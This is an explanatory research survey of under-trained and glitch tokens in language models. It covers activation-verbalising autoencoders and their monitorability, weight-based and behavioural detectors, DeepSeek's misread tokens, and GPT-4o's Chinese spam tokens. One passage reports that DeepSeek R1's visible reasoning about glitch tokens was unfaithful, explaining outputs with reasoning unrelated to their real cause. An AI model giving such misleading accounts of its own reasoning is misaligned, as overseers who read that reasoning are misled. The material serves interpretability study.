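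An untrained copy produced nonsense, because it had never met an activation from a middle layer as an input. The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser on summaries of the text that had led to each activation. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

A reconstructor gets a score of 0 if it always returns the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The summaries alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

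Anthropic, where most of this work took place, explains that nobody knows what an activation encodes, so researchers can't check a description's accuracy directly and instead test how well the activation can be reconstructed from it. A description can allow a good reconstruction and still be inaccurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the general theme of the text right but sometimes make false claims about it, such as naming a king it never mentions. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

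*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this difference. It compares the true description of an activation with descriptions of other activations, and the true one won all 320 comparisons. Against fluent descriptions with one, two or four false claims, it won only 56% to 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A description can therefore be specific to one activation and still be wrong in its details. Rare tokens show the same problem, since GPT-3's misspellings of " strutConnector" were also specific to the token and wrong.

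Another worry is that the verbaliser merely rewrites the nearby text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbaliser's descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) developed a wider set of tests for Qwen3-8B, an open model. In one, they added vectors for known concepts to the model's activations while it processed unrelated text, and checked whether the descriptions mentioned the concept. They left out the xylophone vector because it didn't make Qwen write about xylophones. Scores on all the tests improved early in training, but two later got worse while the reconstructions kept improving, so a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more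 informative description.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) covers activations made by adding and subtracting word vectors to form an analogy. These are closer to the vectors in Watkins's experiment because they don't come directly from any text. The descriptions mostly named the word that completed the analogy and rarely the one subtracted. So the method can work on a constructed vector, at least when it is made from well-trained words.

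Anthropic already uses such tools to audit models before release, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe for Claude Opus 4.6. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company wants better ones because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. People who read only the outputs may therefore miss problems, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. The company's researchers are also developing simpler methods, such as the improved lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*. A lens is a linear map that reads out concepts from a model's intermediate layers. This one filters out spurious tokens, so anyone who used it to study glitch tokens would first have to check that the filter doesn't remove them.

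Bazzani and Mossing's tests don't include under-trained tokens, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried these tools on them. The verbaliser learns from activations on ordinary text, where such tokens rarely appear, so it might give them a default response. An experimenter could measure that default by giving the verbaliser random vectors of the usual length, and could check that it can identify an association when there is one by giving it vectors trained to carry a known meaning.

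## Finding under-trained tokens from a model's weights

Rumbelow and Watkins found their first tokens by accident, then had to prompt GPT-3 with its whole vocabulary to find the rest. That takes at least one query per token, and a model's failure to repeat a token doesn't show whether the token was rare in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the language model developer Cohere ranked the tokens in each of 24 open models by how closely their vectors resembled those of unused tokens. They then prompted each model with only the 2% whose vectors were most similar.

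### Sorting the vocabulary

The procedure starts with the tokeniser alone. It decodes each token into a string and tokenises that string again. If this doesn't return the original token, ordinary text can never produce it, and Land and Bartolo call it unreachable. More than 1,400 emoji that Cohere had added by hand to the vocabulary of its Command R models were unreachable.

Other tokens hold only part of a character. UTF-8 uses two to four bytes for each character outside basic English text, and byte-pair encoding can merge some of those bytes without the rest. Nobody can type such a fragment into a prompt, so the procedure sets these tokens aside along with the unreachable ones. It also separately lists special tokens, which are control markers that developers add by hand, for example to show where a text begins.

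This step also exposed software errors. In OLMo, over 200 tokens made of spaces and line breaks were unreachable, even though many had appeared in the training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a widely used tokeniser library.

### Two indicators

The next step looks at the weights. To find the direction in which the unembeddings of absent tokens drift during training, Land and Bartolo average the unembeddings of n tokens that they know to be unused, such as placeholders reserved for later or byte values that UTF-8 never uses:

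u_ref = (1/n) Σ uⱼ

They then calculate each token's cosine distance from this average:

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · u_ref) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖u_ref‖)

The distance is 0 for a vector in the same direction as the reference, 1 for a perpendicular one and 2 for an opposite one. It is used for models with tied embeddings.

If the embeddings are untied, an even simpler indicator is available, the length of the input embedding:

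sᵢ = ‖eᵢ‖

If a token never appears in the training data, its input embedding gets no gradient, so the embedding either keeps its initial length, which is usually short, or shrinks under weight decay. A short input embedding can therefore indicate an under-trained token, and measuring its length doesn't require a list of known unused tokens.

Here are both indicators for five tokens from the "mox7" vocabulary, using invented vectors. Two placeholder tokens have unembeddings (−2, −4) and (−4, −4), so u_ref is (−3, −4), which has length 5.

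| Token | Times in training text | Unembedding | Distance d | Input length s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60,000 | (4, 3) | 1.96 | 1.2 |
| th | 30,000 | (4, −3) | 1.00 | 1.1 |
| ox | 200 | (−5, 0) | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| mox7 | 1 | (−4, −3) | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| mox | 0 | (−4, −5) | 0.0005 | 0.007 |

For "mox7", the dot product with u_ref is 12 + 12 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so d = 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The input vector for "mox" started at length 1 and shrank by a ten-thousandth at each of 50,000 steps. Both indicators rank "mox" and "mox7" lowest.

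Measures based on the input embedding and the unembedding can give different results for a token that the model often reads but never has to predict, such as a marker for the start of a text. Its input embedding is well trained, but its unembedding looks like that of an unused token.

How well embedding length indicates under-training depends on how the developers applied weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to use the output weights instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, weight decay affected only the weights used in the current step, so the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data never shrank to zero, but short embeddings still predicted under-training well.

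The cosine distance has a different weakness. All the unembeddings in a model can share a large component, as they do in Google's Gemma models, which makes every pair of vectors look more alike. This component has no effect on the probabilities, because adding the same vector to every unembedding shifts all logits equally. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average unembedding before computing the distance. The number of confirmed tokens went from 306 to 302 in Command R and from 3,161 to 3,310 in Gemma 2B. They found no consistent benefit across models and kept the simpler formula.

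### Checking the candidates

The indicators rank tokens but don't set a cut-off, so the last step is to prompt the model with the lowest-ranked 2%. Land and Bartolo wrote three repetitive prompts that a base model can continue. One gives many identical examples of a device copying its input, another imitates an assistant that repeats an unknown word when explaining it, and the third repeats the token several times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt at temperature 0, and the test records the highest probability the model gives to the token being tested. If this stays below 1% for all three prompts, the token is confirmed as under-trained.

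This is a strict test. If a model gives the right token a probability of 5% and writes something else, it has failed to repeat the token, but the test does not confirm that the token is under-trained. The prompts also make copying unusually easy, so some tokens pass the test and still cause trouble in ordinary use.

### What the 2024 survey found

All 24 models had confirmed tokens. These typically made up 5% to 50% of the candidates and 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, though several models fell outside those ranges.

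| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from its own training data | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX's | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT2-xl | GPT-2's | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | Google's | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
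| Gemma 2B | Google's | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

Comparing three of these models comes close to an experiment on the cause. EleutherAI trained Pythia and GPT-J on the same text collection. Pythia's vocabulary also comes from that collection, and Pythia has 14 confirmed tokens. GPT-J took its vocabulary from GPT-2 and has 200. OLMo combines Pythia's vocabulary with different training text and has 178. So a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text produces many under-trained tokens, and neither does so by itself. The " SolidGoldMagikarp" token fits this, since the check confirmed it in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

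The counts depend on the model as well as the data. Gemma 2B has four times as many confirmed tokens as Gemma 7B, though they share a vocabulary, and Command R has 306 compared with 75 for the larger Command R+. In GPT-2, the largest version has more than the medium one, 67 compared with 49. Models of different sizes may have trained on different amounts of text, or some may be better at copying a token they have hardly seen.

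Many of the under-trained tokens are byte fragments, including the byte values that UTF-8 never uses. In GPT-2, even the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, which suggests that OpenAI cleaned the training text in a way that removed them.

Another common kind of under-trained token is a piece left over from a longer token, such as "mox" from "mox7", " TheNitrome" from " TheNitromeFan", or, in Llama 2, " gepublic" from " gepubliceerd" (Dutch for "published"). Sometimes the longer token is under-trained too.

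Placeholder tokens are usually left untrained on purpose, but a few, such as the marker for a hidden word, appeared in the training data. Land and Bartolo think this happened because code and tutorials about language models contained these markers as plain text.

The remaining tokens are leftovers from the text used to build the tokeniser. Gemma's include German words spelled with the long s of old printed books, and translations of "stock photos". The Yi model's include "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", in which the first "n" is probably left over from a line break written as "\n".

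StarCoder2's tokeniser data are public, so the researchers could trace some of its tokens to single files. Several long tokens come from a file that demonstrates very long Java variable names by repeating "Loremipsum"-style filler. Another file, which lists Wordle solutions by Swiss German dialect, added "Ostschwizertütsch" to a vocabulary for programming. A single document can therefore add a token if it repeats a string often enough.

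For models with private weights, Land and Bartolo took candidates from public tokenisers and put them in a list of passwords in Python code. They asked the model to reformat the code without changing the passwords. Claude 2.1 got some of the strings wrong, but none of the candidates caused errors in the Claude 3 models, which appear to use a different tokeniser. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidates.

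### Does an unusual vector mean a rare token?

The method depends on inferring how often a token appeared in training from its vector, and researchers can check that inference only for models with open training data. Land and Bartolo did so with OLMo v1.7, comparing each indicator with the number of times every token occurred in the first pass through the training data. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts across ten orders of magnitude, for common tokens as well as rare ones.

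They also ran the prompts on OLMo's whole vocabulary instead of only the 2% of tokens with the shortest input embeddings. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed, and 175 of those (92%) were in that 2%. The failure rate was 17.6% among those 993 tokens and 0.03% among the rest. Every token with the very shortest embeddings failed.

This is good evidence that the indicators work for OLMo, and it makes them useful for interpreting odd completions. A token that scores close to known unused tokens probably has no learned meaning, so a colourful answer about it likely comes from the prompt or a default. A token that scores slightly further away may have occurred a few times in training, so it is worth looking for the documents that contain it. But this evidence comes from one model, and a researcher would need to recalibrate the scale for a model with different weight decay settings.

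The 17.6% also means that models could repeat most tokens on the shortlist. This affects the 44% share of variable names that *From Where Words Come* reports for StarCoder2, because that figure describes the lowest 2% of the vocabulary, which was not tested with prompts. In a larger version of StarCoder2, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 128 of 968 candidates.

For another comparison with known data, the same paper's researchers trained a small model with 100 million parameters on code and recorded how many repositories (separate software projects) contained each merge of the tokeniser. Tokens from very few repositories mostly had vectors close to those of three dummy tokens that never occurred. "PHPFHIR", for example, came from a single project. Some tokens, such as "urrent" and "verride", occurred in many repositories but still looked under-trained, because the tokeniser nearly always includes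 them in a longer token such as "current" or "override".

A vector can also stand out because its token is common. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* describes clusters of ethically concerning words that stand out in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B. It attributes them to over-representation in the training data, because they dominate some of the directions in which the weights vary most. This is an inference from the weights, not from token counts. If it is right, a search for any unusual vector would find both very rare and very common tokens. Land and Bartolo avoid this problem by measuring similarity to tokens they already know are unused.

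A model's failure to repeat a token also doesn't prove that the token was rare in training. In AI21's Jamba model, the indicators show that the start-of-text marker occurred in training, but the model gives it a probability of only about one in a hundred million when prompted to repeat it. The marker appeared many times in the training input, but presumably never as a token the model had to predict.

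### GlitchHunter

An alternative is to test the model's behaviour. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens and give its length. They counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed any of these tasks. They found 7,895 glitch tokens among 182,517 entries in three vocabularies. Three of the researchers sorted the glitch tokens by hand into five types.

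| Type | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words joined together | "ByPrimaryKey" | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Letters that form no word | "davidjl" | 26% | 6% | 27% |
| Only punctuation and symbols | "}}" followed by quotation marks | 36% | 48% | 5% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | "\GeneratedValue" | 17% | 35% | 2% |
| Contains a non-ASCII character | "réalis" | 13% | 8% | 46% |

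These types are based on how a token looks, so they are little help in explaining why it fails. For example, "réalis" is in the last row because of its accent, but it is probably a piece of a longer French word, so a classification by origin would group it with " gepublic".

The definition also catches tokens that are not under-trained. GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", and Llama 2 13B changed the common German word "wurden" to "werden". The glitch tokens Li and colleagues identified made up between 2% and 3.4% of the text, on average, in three public datasets of instructions and conversations. Under-trained tokens could hardly be that frequent in ordinary text. Llama 2 7B and 13B share a vocabulary and training data, yet only about a third of their glitch tokens overlap. Many of these failures probably reflect how well each model spells and counts.

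The researchers assumed that glitch tokens lie close together in embedding space, and built GlitchHunter to find them without testing every token. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours and divides the network into clusters. It then tests a random 5% of each cluster, discards clusters where the sample contains no glitch token, and repeats the process with the remaining tokens until nothing changes. On average this took 73 minutes per model, compared with about six hours to test the full vocabulary.

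The method can miss glitch tokens because it samples each cluster. If a cluster has 100 tokens and 10 of them glitch, a sample of five contains none of the 10 about 58% of the time, and the method then drops the whole cluster. Li and colleagues report an average precision of 99.44% (the share of flagged tokens that were glitch tokens) and a recall of 63.20% (the share of all glitch tokens that the method found).

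The recall figures may be unreliable. One of the baselines picks half of the vocabulary at random, so it should find about half of the glitch tokens, but its reported recall is 39%.

### GlitchMiner

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, make a different assumption, that a model is uncertain what to write when it has to repeat a glitch token. They measure this with the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities:

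H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of one token and rises as the probability spreads over more of them. The search works as follows:

1. Start from one token and find its 32 nearest neighbours in embedding space.
2. Estimate the entropy for each neighbour t from the current token c with H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e꜀), where ∇H is the gradient of the entropy with respect to the embedding.
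3. Test the eight neighbours with the highest estimates.
4. Move to the one with the highest true entropy and repeat.

The estimate saves time because a single gradient covers all 32 neighbours. It is accurate only over short distances, and the search found far fewer glitch tokens without the restriction to neighbours.

A token counts as a glitch token here only if the model's top choice is wrong for all three repetition prompts. This excludes failures caused by the wording of a single prompt. The token's spelling and length are not criteria.

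Wu and colleagues compared the three detectors on ten models, with each detector proposing 2,000 tokens per model. On average, 980 of GlitchMiner's proposed tokens were glitch tokens (49%), compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method (44%) and 83 for GlitchHunter (4%). On Llama 2 7B, GlitchMiner found 532 and Land and Bartolo's method found 186, but on Qwen2.5 7B, Land and Bartolo's method found slightly more, 1,893 to 1,839.

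The comparison favours GlitchMiner somewhat, because its search maximises entropy on one of the three prompts used to decide whether a token glitches. The 4% for GlitchHunter is also hard to reconcile with the 99% that Li and colleagues reported. The stricter definition should lower the figure, but probably not that far. On Llama 2 7B, GlitchHunter found 126 of the tokens that meet the stricter definition. A method that finds 65% of all glitch tokens should have found at least about 340 of them, if they are as easy to find as the others.

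Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of a glitch. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", code-davinci-002 gave "disperse" and "distribute" nearly equal probability, so its entropy was at least 1.1, while text-davinci-003 gave "distribute" almost all the probability, so its entropy was below 0.03. Both models were wrong, but a search for uncertainty would rank the token high in the first and low in the second. GlitchMiner may therefore miss confident substitutions, which are some of the most interesting glitches. Land and Bartolo's indicators avoid this problem because they rank tokens without using the model's answer.

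### How common such tokens are now

The number of glitch tokens in a model depends heavily on the definition, as the counts for two generations of Llama show. Land and Bartolo tested the base versions, while the others tested chat-tuned versions.

| Rule | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 or 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right token below 1% on three prompts (Land and Bartolo) | 20 | 556 |
| Wrong top choice on three prompts (Wu and colleagues) | at least 532 | at least 1,164 |
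| Fails one request to repeat (*GlitchPatch*) | not tested | 11,733 |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length (Li and colleagues; *GlitchPatch*) | about 2,300 | 22,026 |

The figure of 2,300 follows from the number of tokens GlitchHunter found and its reported recall. For the newer Llama, the loosest rule gives 40 times as many tokens as the strictest.

*GlitchPatch* (October 2026) has the most useful recent scans because they cover every token of ten models, including several from 2026.

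| Model | Vocabulary | Fails repetition | Fails any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 9.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 248,320 | 7.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, fails to repeat 9.1% of its vocabulary, so the newer models are only slightly better by this measure. They fail on more tokens in total because their vocabularies are larger. Gemma 4 31B, for example, fails to repeat 21,740 tokens.

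Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense. The scans require an exact copy after one short request, and they include the partial characters that the other methods leave out. The smaller Gemma 4 model also fails more often than the larger one, which has the same vocabulary, as expected if some failures come from limited ability.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the strict test confirmed about one token for every 21 that failed a simple repetition test. As a rough estimate, the same rate would give Qwen3.8 about 800 severely under-trained tokens, or 0.3% of its vocabulary. But the rate may well differ between model families, since the strict test confirmed 1.6% of Qwen1.5's vocabulary as under-trained. Running Land and Bartolo's procedure on the newer models, whose weights are public, would settle the question.

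Developers can also reduce the number of under-trained tokens when they build the tokeniser. *From Where Words Come* modifies byte-pair encoding to skip any merge found in fewer than 20 repositories. With this change, new Java code used 20,741 of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, up from 19,585. *MUTANT* compares two vocabularies that are identical for the first 90% of their entries. One fills the rest with more pieces of words, and the other with multi-word phrases. The model with the phrases had far fewer tokens whose vectors resembled those of unused tokens.

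## DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss: clues to what was in the training data

StarCoder2's developers published the text used to build its vocabulary, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens to single files. DeepSeek and OpenAI have not published the equivalent text, and several people have tried to infer it from strange tokens. These attempts involve three claims that are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

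| Claim | Evidence for it | What doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The string was in the tokeniser's corpus | It has its own token, and nobody added it by hand | How the model answers |
| The string was in the model's training text | The model knows something specific about the token, or its input embedding has clearly moved during training | The token's existence, or a failure to repeat it |
| The model learned what the string means | It explains or uses the token correctly, more often than a guess would | A correct copy |

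### What the existence of a token proves

A token shows that its string was frequent in the tokeniser's corpus, but a company other than the model's developer may have collected that corpus. Qwen and GLM-4, for example, extend an older OpenAI vocabulary, so some of their tokens reflect text that OpenAI collected.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, ask whether a token can also show that a particular dataset was in the corpus. In their simplified model, a string becomes a token if it occurs at least θ times. The evidence from one token is then a ratio:

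P(token exists | dataset included) / P(token exists | dataset left out)

Suppose a string must occur θ = 1,000 times in the corpus to become a token, and a lottery slogan occurs 900 times in a collection of spam pages. If the collection was left out, the slogan must occur 1,000 times in the rest of the corpus, which might have a probability of 2%. If it was included, 100 occurrences in the rest are enough, with a probability of perhaps 50%. Finding the slogan among the tokens therefore multiplies the odds that the collection was included by 25. A common word would become a token either way, so finding it leaves the odds unchanged.

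To estimate which tokens are rare, Jain and colleagues train their own tokenisers on similar data, with and without the dataset in question. They need 8 to 20 tokenisers, compared with 96 for the earlier method they try to improve on. They also find that removing rare tokens from a vocabulary doesn't fully hide the dataset, because the tokeniser then splits the dataset's strings in unusual ways.

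All of this concerns the tokeniser's corpus. As with "mox7", the text used to train the model may be different.

### DeepSeek's misread tokens

The post *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* (2025) describes about a day of experiments searching for glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and in R1, a model built on V3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gwern, in *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, names the post's author as Henry. The programmer Simon Willison linked to the post on 26 January 2025.

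Henry started with V3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and removed those with nonstandard characters, which left 70,698. This removed the Chinese tokens because they looked like broken text, although a commenter pointed out that most of them decode normally. Henry asked V3 to repeat each remaining token in two slightly different prompts, discarded trivial differences such as extra spaces, and sorted the rest by hand.

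| Token | What DeepSeek read instead | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| "eredWriter" | "BufferedWriter" | Program code |
| "CHANTABILITY" | "MERCHANTABILITY" | Software licences |
| "everydaycalculation" | "percentcalc", "VisualFractions" | Websites about arithmetic |
| "SetSavedPoint" | "SetValue", "SerializeField" | Code for the Unity game engine |
| "kasarangang" | "°C", "temperature" | Cebuano Wikipedia |
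| "referentziak" | A word that fits the sentence, nothing, or the previous word again | Unknown |
| " Nameeee" | Arrows, emoji, "MR" | Unknown |

Both prompts put the token in quotation marks, so the search missed some glitch tokens. For example, "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token, but an opening quotation mark in front of it makes the tokeniser split it into familiar pieces. A commenter who tried the token said that DeepSeek always took it for "^", which is the usual sign for a superscript. The model therefore seems to have learned what the token means even though it couldn't copy it.

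The token "kasarangang" is the best evidence in the set of real training text. It means "moderate" in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, and nothing in its spelling suggests temperature. Henry's explanation is that Cebuano Wikipedia often uses the word to describe climates. A program called Lsjbot wrote most of that Wikipedia from templates, which would explain why a few words are so frequent. The same program wrote many articles in Swedish, another language on Henry's list. When asked to repeat "tterligare", a piece of the Swedish word for "additional", DeepSeek answered "Tillägg", which means "addition".

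The website names are somewhat weaker evidence. The token "everydaycalculation" led to other names for arithmetic tools, which suggests that DeepSeek had learned what kind of website it named. But Henry gives no counts, and unrelated tokens also led to arithmetic.

There is no similar evidence that " Nameeee" has a meaning for DeepSeek. Asked who "John Nameeee" was, DeepSeek wrote about John McCain, John the Baptist or "John MP3". Asked to add " Nameeee" to itself, it sometimes added one and one. When the token appeared on its own, DeepSeek read it as "{{" or "Mughal". These readings depend on the prompt, as expected if the token carries almost no information. Some of the odd symbols also appeared for "EDMFunc" and "kasarangang", so they are probably default outputs for DeepSeek, like " newcom" in GPT-3. The readings are therefore not evidence that the string was in DeepSeek's training text.

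Henry suspects that tokens like "referentziak" hardly occurred in training because DeepSeek built the tokeniser from a different dataset. This is plausible, but he only tested completions. DeepSeek's weights are public, so researchers could test the idea with the indicators from *Fishing for Magikarp*.

### What R1's reasoning adds

R1's visible reasoning can show several guesses about a token where an ordinary answer shows one. With "MentionsView", the reasoning often switched between interpretations of the token and contradicted itself. Like asking the same question many times, this shows that no interpretation is much stronger than the others. The reasoning can also reveal weak associations, such as between "numbersaplenty" and words related to thousands, like "millennia".

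R1's written reasoning is much less reliable as an explanation of the mistake. R1 can't inspect its embeddings or look up its training documents. It generates the reasoning one token at a time from the same uninformative input, and each guess becomes part of the text it continues. If it first misreads "MentionsView" as "Mendeley", a program for managing references, the rest of the reasoning may make sense for Mendeley and contain no sign that R1 couldn't read the word.

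When R1 was given a glitch token on its own, its reasoning could be very wrong. For most of the English glitch tokens, it sometimes answered a very specific arithmetic question that nobody had asked. In those cases the reasoning was about that question, so it can't have reported the real cause of the output. At other times, R1 treated the token as the control marker that ends its reasoning, and the reasoning broke off.

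That marker is a glitch token for R1, but V3 reads it normally. Henry sent it to V3 first and then switched the conversation to R1, which identified it correctly from V3's reply. R1 kept trying to end its reasoning, treated its own text as messages from the user and went into a loop. The surrounding text can evidently supply a meaning that the token's vector lacks, which is another reason not to assume that a model's confident explanation of a token was learned in training.

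Henry did not test whether R1's reasoning reflects the real reason it misread the token. A researcher could test this by supplying R1's first guess, using a different word each time, and letting it continue. If R1 justified every supplied word equally well, its justifications would contain no information about why it misread the token.

### GPT-4o's Chinese spam tokens

Henry's search left out the tokens that caused OpenAI the most trouble. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens that encodes non-English languages more efficiently. Tianle Cai, then at Princeton University, looked at its longest Chinese tokens and found phrases from gambling and pornography. The longest, at about ten characters, advertised free Japanese pornographic videos. *MIT Technology Review* reported this the same month (the AI Incident Database reproduces the article). OpenAI did not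 answer the magazine's questions before publication.

Cai told the magazine that the corpus behind the tokeniser "is not clean" (reprinted in Fanatical Futurist, 2024). The vocabulary alone cannot show more than this. According to the article, the likely explanation was that spammers insert advertisements into unrelated websites, and a crawler collects them along with ordinary pages.

*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the first systematic count of polluted Chinese tokens, defined as those whose content is undesirable, uncommon or useless by the standards of mainstream Chinese. Six experts and six students labelled GPT-4o's tokens, using a search engine to help with slang. The token 青青草, for example, literally means "green grass" but refers to a pornographic app.

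| Category | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Online gambling | 459 | 27.7% |
| Adult content | 219 | 13.2% |
| Online video | 47 | 2.8% |
| Anomalous phrases | 34 | 2.1% |
| Unofficial online games | 14 | 0.8% |
| Total | 773 | 46.6% |

"Long" here means more than two characters. The paper's abstract puts gambling and pornography at "more than 23%", but the first two rows add up to 40.9%. The lower figure matches the share of all polluted categories among 3,920 labelled tokens, which is 23.3%. Either way the proportion is very large, and OpenAI kept the vocabulary for later models, including GPT-5.

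For other companies' models, Zhang and colleagues used an automatic detector. It flagged 118 tokens in BLOOM, 48 in Qwen and 17 in DeepSeek-V3. The experts found none in GPT-4's older vocabulary. The detector was rather strict, flagging the ordinary phrases for "sexual disease" and "play game" in DeepSeek and the name of the game *League of Legends* in GLM-4. So the real gap between GPT-4o and the rest is probably even wider than the difference in counts.

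### Did GPT-4o learn what they mean?

Zhang and colleagues also asked ten OpenAI models to explain and to repeat the tokens. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the explanations were right.

| Model | Explains normal tokens | Explains polluted tokens | Repeats normal tokens | Repeats polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 44% | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4.5 | 82% | 48% | 97% | 60% |
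| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 46% | 97% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 89% | 31% | 90% | 33% |

GPT-4 Turbo is a good control because its older vocabulary splits the same strings into shorter tokens. It repeated every string, so the strings themselves are not hard to copy. It had some trouble explaining them, probably because some are obscure brand names or sentence fragments. Its score dropped by 14 points from normal to polluted tokens, while GPT-4o's dropped by 44, so roughly 30 points of GPT-4o's drop come from something other than the difficulty of the phrases.

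Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that GPT "cannot understand" these tokens, since GPT-4o explained 44% of them correctly. A single token doesn't contain its spelling, so a correct explanation normally requires that the token appeared in the model's training data. All three claims are therefore probably true for a good part of the list. For the rest, the failures could mean that the tokens never occurred in training, that they occurred rarely, or that the model learned to ignore them.

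They suggest that the spam was common in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but missing from the later stages. As an example, they examined one Chinese news page in mC4, a public collection of web text. The article was normal, but the page began and ended with spam, and the name of one lottery game appeared 67 times. The page is good evidence of how such phrases enter a corpus, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI removed them before training GPT-4o.

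### From a token's number to its frequency

The most ambitious part of the study tries to calculate how much spam there was. Byte-pair encoding merges frequent pairs first, so tokens with low numbers are usually more common than tokens with high ones. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that the frequency F of token number i follows a power law:

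F(i) = e^a · i^b

If b were −1 and token 10,000 occurred 2 million times, token 200,000 would occur about 100,000 times. To find a and b, they trained tokenisers on public corpora, counted the tokens, and applied quantile regression, which fits a line so that a chosen share of the points lies below it. One fit gives a median estimate, and two others give a lower and an upper bound.

Bounds from one public corpus usually held for another, containing at least 96% of the true frequencies. The exception was Dolma, where bounds from the other corpora contained only 60% to 69%. To test the whole method, the researchers estimated how much of the Chinese text in mC4 was polluted. Their estimate was 3.13% and the true figure was 2.14%, so it was about 46% too high but still good enough for a rough size.

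For GPT-4o, they picked the name of a Japanese adult-film actress, token 185,946. The formula gave it a share of 0.000085% of the text. They then divided this by the name's share of the text on related web pages and concluded that such pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. These figures imply that the name accounts for about one byte in 6,000 on those pages. If the pages in OpenAI's corpus used the name twice as often, the estimate would be 0.25%.

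They checked the figure by mixing such pages into the Pile, a public and mostly English corpus, at 0.5%. A tokeniser trained on this mixture gave the name the number 181,497, close to the original, and three fragments of the name also got numbers close to those in GPT-4o's vocabulary. Shares clearly above or below 0.5% did not match. The check doesn't measure the same thing as the headline figure, though, because its 0.5% is a share of the whole mixture, not just of its Chinese part. If a corpus were 5% Chinese, 0.5% of the whole would be 10% of the Chinese text.

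The finding that the name appeared about 2.6 times as often as 您好, a polite "hello", seems to be mostly an effect of length. The greeting is token 188,633, which differs from the name's token number by only 1.4%, so the power law should give the two nearly the same frequency. But the formula that Zhang and colleagues cite for the comparison multiplies each frequency by the token's size in bytes. The name has five characters and the greeting two, which alone gives a ratio of 2.5. It is still remarkable that the two were about equally common.

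All these estimates describe the corpus used to train the tokeniser. Zhang and colleagues present them as estimates of GPT-4o's training data, but acknowledge that they can't verify them. If OpenAI filtered out spam before training the model, spam could have made up a much smaller share of its training data than of the tokeniser's corpus.

### The embeddings of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with public weights, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The *gpt-oss* model card describes the training data only in general terms, but the models use GPT-4o's vocabulary with some added control markers. Because the weights are public, researchers could now look at the models' vectors for the Chinese tokens in that vocabulary.

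Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the length of each input embedding. About 936 have a length of around 2, and these belong to reserved markers, some single bytes and one garbled string that seems to mix two Chinese text encodings. Finke thinks these embeddings were untrained and shrunk by weight decay, though they could also have started short and stayed that way.

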